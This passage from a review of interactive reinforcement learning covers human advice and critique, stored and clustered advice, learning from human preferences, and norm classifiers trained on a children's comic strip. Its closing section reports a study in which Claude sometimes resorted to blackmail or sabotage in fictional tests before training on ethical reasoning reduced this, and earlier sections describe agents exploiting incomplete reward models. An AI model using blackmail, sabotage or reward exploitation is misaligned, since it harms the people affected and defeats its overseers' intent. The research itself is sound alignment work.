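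*Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning* measured how accurate people are in a trial with 20 university students, ten giving action advice and ten giving critique. The task was Mountain Car, in which a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. *Persistent Rule-based Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Bignold, Cruz and colleagues, 2021) reports that students giving action advice did so on 47 percent of steps and were right 95 percent of the time. Those giving critique did so on 27 percent of steps and were right 48 percent of the time, no better than chance.

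Delay probably explains the difference between advice and critique. A "go right" that arrives a moment late usually still applies, because the best action in Mountain Car seldom changes from one step to the next, but the agent applies a late "bad" to a different action from the one the person meant. This supports Frazier and Riedl's choice of advice over critique.

These advisers gave advice about nine times as often as the 2019 oracle that advised most often, and were nearly as accurate as the perfect one. But the experimenters had told them the best strategy beforehand, and they had only two directions to choose from and about half a second for each step. A maze that the teacher can only partly see would be harder. Most of their mistakes fell in the middle of the valley, where the best action flips, probably because the advice came too late. The equivalent in Minecraft would be a "turn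 left" that arrives one step past the junction. An oracle that mixes in random advice does not reproduce this kind of mistake.

### Advice that lasts

Frazier and Riedl left out the part of Newtonian Action Advice that stored instructions for later visits. Francisco Cruz and several co-authors have been working separately on stored advice, starting with how to handle wrong advice. Krening's agent always obeyed a stored instruction, so it kept following a wrong one until the teacher corrected it. Bignold and colleagues instead had their agent follow stored advice 80 percent of the time at first, and reduced that probability by 5 percent each episode. By the time the agent stops relying on the advice, its own Q-values should reflect whatever was useful in it.

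They also let teachers give rules, such as "if there is an obstacle on the left, turn right". When a teacher disagrees with a rule's recommendation, the program shows the current situation beside the one that prompted the rule. The teacher points out the difference that matters, and the program adds it as an exception. In simulations, stored advice substantially improved learning with fewer interactions. Rules worked about as well as advice for single situations and required far fewer interactions.

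Storing advice by exact situation works only if situations recur exactly, so Nguyen and colleagues grouped similar situations into clusters and stored advice for each cluster. With a simulated adviser that matched the human figures from Mountain Car, a Cart-Pole agent that kept advice learned the task about 100 episodes sooner than one that discarded it. The gain was slight in a simulated robot navigation task. *Broad-persistent Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning Scenarios* (2022) reports that the quality of the clustering greatly affects how fast the agent learns and whether it converges. The method used only three clusters for Cart-Pole and four for the robot. On Frazier and Riedl's map, clusters based on appearance would presumably group both directions of the hedge corridor together, so both would share the same stored advice.

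Liang and Cruz (2026), in *Broad-Persistent Advising in Interactive Reinforcement Learning via Latent State Encoding*, replace the clusters with a neural network, the encoder, which takes the last 16 situations as input instead of one. They first train it to predict what a skilled teacher would do after each such sequence. The encoder turns the sequence into a list of numbers, and the agent stores advice under that list. When no advice arrives, the agent searches for stored lists that closely resemble the current one, takes the five best matches, and uses the majority vote or average of their advice if they agree well enough. As in the earlier methods, the agent reuses advice with a probability that starts at 80 percent and declines, but the decline is slower.

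They tested the method with nine random seeds on four tasks: Cart-Pole, a version of it with continuous forces, a simulated four-legged robot called Ant, and a version of Ant that could not observe its own forward and sideways speed. The advisers were trained networks that gave advice on half of all steps. Agents with the encoder learned faster early on in every task. An agent that needed an exact match to reuse advice did so 18 times on average in Cart-Pole, once in the continuous version and never in either Ant task. Krening's dictionary would have had the same problem in Minecraft.

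In the ordinary Ant task, clusters supplied advice more often than the encoder (about 142,000 times against 120,000 to 127,000, depending on the encoder's design), yet the encoder's agents learned faster at first. Matching advice to the right situation seems to have mattered more than reusing it often. Later in training, performance in the continuous version of Cart-Pole fell as the agent kept averaging advice that no longer fitted. In Ant, accepting looser matches sped up early learning but prevented the agent from converging. Reducing the adviser's accuracy to 90 percent still hurt performance, because the encoder finds relevant advice without checking whether it is correct.

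The two Ant tasks nearly provide the comparison missing in 2019, between the same problem with and without hidden information. Liang and Cruz report a greater improvement when information was hidden, which fits the idea that advice can make up for what an agent cannot see. But the encoder had access to 16 past situations and the learner only four, so some of the gain may come from a longer memory. They acknowledge that some may also come from the teacher's actions used to train the encoder. This training requires much more than occasional advice such as "go east", because the teacher must already be able to do the task.

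Golivand and colleagues reduced the teacher's work by having the agent ask for advice. After each round of training, the agent asks an expert about the situation in which its policy is most uncertain about which action to take, with a limit of three to five questions in total. The expert can also specify when the advice applies. In Seaquest, an Atari submarine game, "move up" might come with the condition "oxygen is low". After 300,000 training steps, the agent averaged 110 points with such conditions and 40 without them. The method requires another program to extract a description of the scene as objects and relations from the image.

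### Stronger learning algorithms

Frazier and Riedl tested only a deep Q-network, but suggested that maps like theirs would be extremely difficult for more sophisticated algorithms too. Minecraft agents have since improved greatly. DreamerV3, which Danijar Hafner and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2025, learned to collect diamonds from scratch, without human demonstrations or advice. Its successor Dreamer 4, also from 2025, learned to do so from recorded play, without practising in the game. Collecting a diamond takes thousands of actions and many intermediate steps, such as making tools. Both systems learn a model that predicts what will happen next, and both carry information forward from earlier frames.

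The game's repetitive blocks evidently did not stop these agents. Neither result tests Frazier and Riedl's prediction, though, because an agent can find diamonds in many places, while theirs had to cross one particular corridor in the right direction. The robot-arm experiment by Osterberg and colleagues, in which adding a memory solved the problem, is a closer comparison. The prediction probably holds even for powerful algorithms if they act on a single image or a short sequence of images, but it is doubtful for algorithms with a longer memory.

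## From faster learning to intended behaviour, up to 2026

Frazier and Riedl judged advice by how soon it helped an agent collect the game's reward. Krening and Feigh asked whether human instruction should shorten training or let a person teach the agent to do the task the way they want. They argue that the agent's final policy is unimportant if only training time matters. If the person's way of doing the task matters, the reward function is a problem, because a researcher wrote it before the person arrived. The agent may follow instructions at first but later settle on whatever earns the most reward, leaving the teacher feeling ignored and powerless.

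### Two routes past the radiation

Krening and Feigh illustrate the difference with two routes through Radiation World. The 10-step route, the shortest, took only two instructions and earned a reward of 102, but it runs right beside the radiation. For the other route, an oracle gave four instructions: "right", "down", "left", and then "right" again immediately after the rescue. This agent kept away from the radiation and finished every episode in 12 steps, with a reward of 100.

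The agent apparently loses one point per step and nothing extra for walking beside the radiation, since adding the number of steps to the reward gives 112 for both routes (102 + 10 and 100 + 12). The safer route therefore earns two points less, and an agent that explored enough and maximized its reward would choose the other one. A designer could fix this by subtracting more than two points for passing close to the radiation, but only if they had anticipated the problem.

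The agent stays on the safer route because it stores advice and always follows what it has stored. It took exactly 12 steps even in the first episode, before it had learned anything, so the instructions must have determined nearly every move. The test therefore shows that the agent obeys, but gives little evidence of what it has learned to value. If someone deleted the stored advice and let the agent explore, its Q-values would eventually lead it back past the radiation.

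This may not matter to the teacher as long as the advice stays in place. The 24 people who trained Krening and Feigh's agents rated the Newtonian agent better than the one that learned from critique at doing the task as they intended (p = 0.035).

### What the Minecraft agent keeps

The Minecraft agents store no advice for later visits, so any lasting influence has to come through the network. Suppose a teacher wants the agent to go around a building, which takes 40 actions to the goal instead of 30. The detour lowers the score by only 5 points out of nearly 18,000. But the agent maximizes discounted reward, and at the point where the routes part, the goal is worth 15,000 × 0.95^30, or about 3,220, by the direct route and 15,000 × 0.95^40, or about 1,930, by the detour. (This leaves out the corridor bonuses and the small penalty for each action.)

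Following the detour many times would not change this preference once the agent had good estimates for both routes. Frazier and Riedl's Q-learning update values the action that leads to the fork by the best action available there, whatever the agent actually does next. That gives 0.95 × 3,220, or about 3,060, even if the teacher sends the agent on the detour every time. A related algorithm, SARSA, uses the action the agent actually takes next, so constant advice would lower the value to 0.95 × 1,930, or about 1,830. In Q-learning, advice affects which experiences the agent has, but the agent still values each situation as if it will choose the best actions from then on.

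The confidence check then removes the teacher's remaining influence, so a confident agent would tend to drop advice that lowers its reward. The teacher can choose the route only while the agent is unsure of its own estimates, which makes sense if advice is meant to get the agent through a confusing stretch of maze.

This conflict never arose in the 2019 experiment, because no teacher wanted the agent to take a longer route. Frazier and Riedl make no claim about alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend.

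The argument that the agent would drop advice that reduced its reward depends on the agent having perfect estimates. The Minecraft agents had only a neural network's approximations and, in most of the reported comparisons, a few hundred episodes. An agent that its teacher always sent around the building might hardly ever have tried the direct route. Its Q-value for that route would be a guess based on similar images, and if the guess was too low, the agent would keep taking the detour after it stopped listening to the teacher.

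Early experience can also affect the network itself. *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a tendency to overfit initial experiences that damages later learning. In one experiment, training an agent too heavily on its first interactions could ruin the rest of its training. In another, an affected agent collected data that was good enough to learn from, but could not learn from it. *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey, reports that researchers have since moved away from early overfitting as the explanation and now look to measurable changes in the network, such as neurons that stop responding and weights that grow too large.

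So advice could affect the final policy, although neither work tested this. Advice would be an unreliable way to get an agent to respect someone's wishes, because random mistakes in it could also affect the policy, and the teacher can't control which effects last.

### Letting people define the task

A more direct solution is to remove the game's reward and train the agent on people's judgements alone. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) did this in Minecraft with a method called Deep COACH. The agent was in a 10 by 10 room with a gold block in the middle, and it could move forward or rotate left or right. A person watched and critiqued it.

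Each piece of feedback makes the agent's recent actions more or less likely, after a shift of one step to allow for the person's reaction time. The latest action counts in full, the one before it 35 percent as much, and the one before that about 12 percent. A few dozen corrections could not teach a large network to interpret images from scratch, so the experimenters first trained a network to compress and reconstruct 10,000 images from random wandering. They then froze the compressing part, so that feedback only had to adjust two small layers above it.

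The trainers taught the agent to walk to the gold block and, separately, to patrol the edge of the room clockwise. Patrolling is easy to recognize but awkward to write as a reward. If the agent earned points at each corner and lost them for crossing the middle, it could stand in one corner and collect points forever. With human feedback, the agent learned each task in 10 to 15 minutes, from fewer than 100 signals. It sometimes cut through the middle of the room late in training, but usually corrected itself.

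Towards the end the trainers gave almost no feedback, and the agent went on patrolling. It had no score that could lead it to other behaviour. The result is still modest, because both trainers had co-written the paper and knew how the algorithm worked, and a small room is much easier than a maze with a distant goal.

The method also needs someone to watch the agent throughout, which becomes impractical when training takes thousands of hours of play. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, dealt with this by training a second network, the reward model, to predict people's judgements. A person sees two clips of the agent, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one. The reward model gives every moment in a clip a number, and the totals for clips A and B, written R_A and R_B, predict the choice:

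P(A preferred to B) = exp(R_A) / (exp(R_A) + exp(R_B))

The predicted chance of preferring A is 50 percent if the totals are equal, 73 percent if A is ahead by 1, and 88 percent if A is ahead by 2. Training adjusts the reward model until its predictions fit the choices people made. Meanwhile, an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trains the agent to maximize the predicted reward, so people need to judge less than 1 percent of what the agent does.

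Christiano and colleagues used 900 comparisons, made in less than an hour, to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips. In Enduro, an Atari racing game in which the player is supposed to overtake other cars, they used about 1,300 comparisons to teach an agent to drive level with the other cars instead, which it did for much of each episode. Frazier and Riedl's advice scheme could not have taught this reliably, because the game would still have rewarded overtaking.

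The agent still maximizes a reward, however, and the reward model can be wrong. When Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons only at the start of training, agents playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and repeated the same rally endlessly. The comparisons came from a program that preferred whichever clip scored more, so human error did not cause the failure. The reward model was trained only on early play and captured only part of the goal. Christiano and colleagues conclude that feedback has to continue while the agent learns.

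Language model developers later adopted this approach under the name reinforcement learning from human feedback. Frazier and Riedl mention the 2017 work only as a form of critique.

### Norms from a comic strip

Frazier and Riedl studied intended behaviour in separate work with Md Sultan Al Nahian and Brent Harrison of the University of Kentucky. They proposed giving an agent a general sense of acceptable behaviour before it starts a task, so that nobody has to teach the agent what is acceptable in every new setting. They call behaviour normative if it conforms to a society's expectations.

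The examples came from *Goofus & Gallant*, a comic strip in the American children's magazine *Highlights*. Gallant always behaves properly and Goofus never does, so the character's name serves as the label. In *Learning Norms from Stories* (2019), Frazier, Al Nahian and colleagues took 1,387 sentences from strips published between 1995 and 2017 and replaced the names with pronouns. They trained several classifiers on half the sentences and tested them on the rest. The best, based on the language model BERT, was right 90.8 percent of the time. Twenty people who judged sentences from the strip agreed with its labels 81.8 percent of the time.

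The BERT classifier was less accurate on other kinds of story. It correctly classified 74 percent of plot points from *Plotto*, a handbook for fiction writers, and 65 percent of sentences from science fiction summaries. Further training on each kind of text raised these figures to 84 and 87 percent.

Al Nahian, Frazier and colleagues (2021), in *Training Value-Aligned Reinforcement Learning Agents Using a Normative Prior*, used the classifier to guide agents in three text-based worlds. At each step the agent's network gives every available action a score. The classifier reads a short description of each action and produces two numbers, one for normative and one for non-normative. The program multiplies the network's score by the difference between them:

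new score = network's score × (normative − non-normative)

The agent then picks an action at random, with higher-scoring actions more likely. Suppose the network gives "stamp the form" 2.0 and "help the customer" 1.5. If these are the only choices, stamping is 62 percent likely. If the classifier's differences are 0.5 for stamping and 1.0 for helping, the new scores are 1.0 and 1.5, and helping becomes 62 percent likely.

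As printed, the formula goes wrong when the network's score is negative. An action with a score of −1 and a classifier difference of −1 gets a new score of +1, so the agent becomes more likely to do something that both the network and the classifier rated poorly. Al Nahian and colleagues do not discuss this case.

In Clerk World, one of the three settings, the agent works in a post office with ten scattered forms. It earns a small reward for each form it stamps and a larger one for finishing. It can also help or talk to customers and a coworker, but each time it does, it loses the chance to earn a reward for one randomly chosen form. The agent without the classifier learned to ignore people and earned the most. The agent with re-ranked actions earned about 40 percent of the highest score observed, but was two to six times more normative throughout training.

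Two other agents used the classifier to change the reward instead, and they learned to help almost nobody. Al Nahian and colleagues suggest that the extra reward did not make up for the lost forms. A simpler reason may be that these agents multiplied the game's reward by the classifier's output. The game gave no reward for helping a customer, so the result was zero whatever the classifier's output.

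Re-ranking is policy shaping, like the advice in Minecraft, but its influence lasts because the program applies the classifier at every step, regardless of the network's confidence. The learning rule also differs. Like SARSA, it estimates the value of each situation using the action the agent actually takes next, so the network's estimates account for the agent sometimes stopping to help.

It is less clear that the agent behaved as people would want. Al Nahian and colleagues counted an action as normative if the task did not require it and it did not cause the task to fail. If the agent could "look" or "wait" in the post office, those actions would have counted too. The classifier's judgements were also sometimes strange. On average, it rated descriptions of making fun of others as more normative than not, and descriptions of going north as less normative than not. In another of the worlds,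 rewording the descriptions alone changed an agent's behaviour. Al Nahian and colleagues also acknowledge that the norms are those of one Western comic strip, and that reversing the classifier's output would produce an agent that prefers to break them.

Labelling an action good or bad also leaves out the reason. *The Goofus & Gallant Story Corpus for Practical Value Alignment* (2025) adds the comic's pictures and a second task, in which a classifier identifies the social principle that an action follows or violates.

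### Teaching the reasons

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tested whether giving reasons helps guidance carry over to new situations. Claude, Anthropic's language model, had sometimes used blackmail or sabotage in fictional tests that gave it a strong goal and an unethical way to pursue it. The researchers first trained it on about 10,000 examples that closely resembled the tests, in which an AI rejected the unethical option. This reduced the rate of misbehaviour only from 22 to 15 percent. When the answers in the examples also discussed the ethics of the choice, the rate fell to about 3 percent.

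They then tried examples in which a user faces a dilemma and the AI gives thoughtful advice. These were much less like the tests, because the AI had no temptation of its own to resist, but 3 million tokens (word fragments) of them worked as well on the tests as 85 million tokens of the test-like examples with ethical reasoning. They also did better on a broader assessment of behaviour. The quality of the advice was crucial. Without a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the principles Anthropic had written for Claude, the rate was 19 percent.

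In the Minecraft experiment's terms, the first set of examples resembles an oracle that shows the right action in each situation. Such guidance carried over poorly, even to similar situations. The comparison is loose because a language model, unlike a deep Q-network that sees only images, can learn from an explanation. Kutasov and colleagues do not believe their methods would stop a model from learning to exploit flawed rewards. They say full alignment will also require rewards consistent with the principles the model has been taught.
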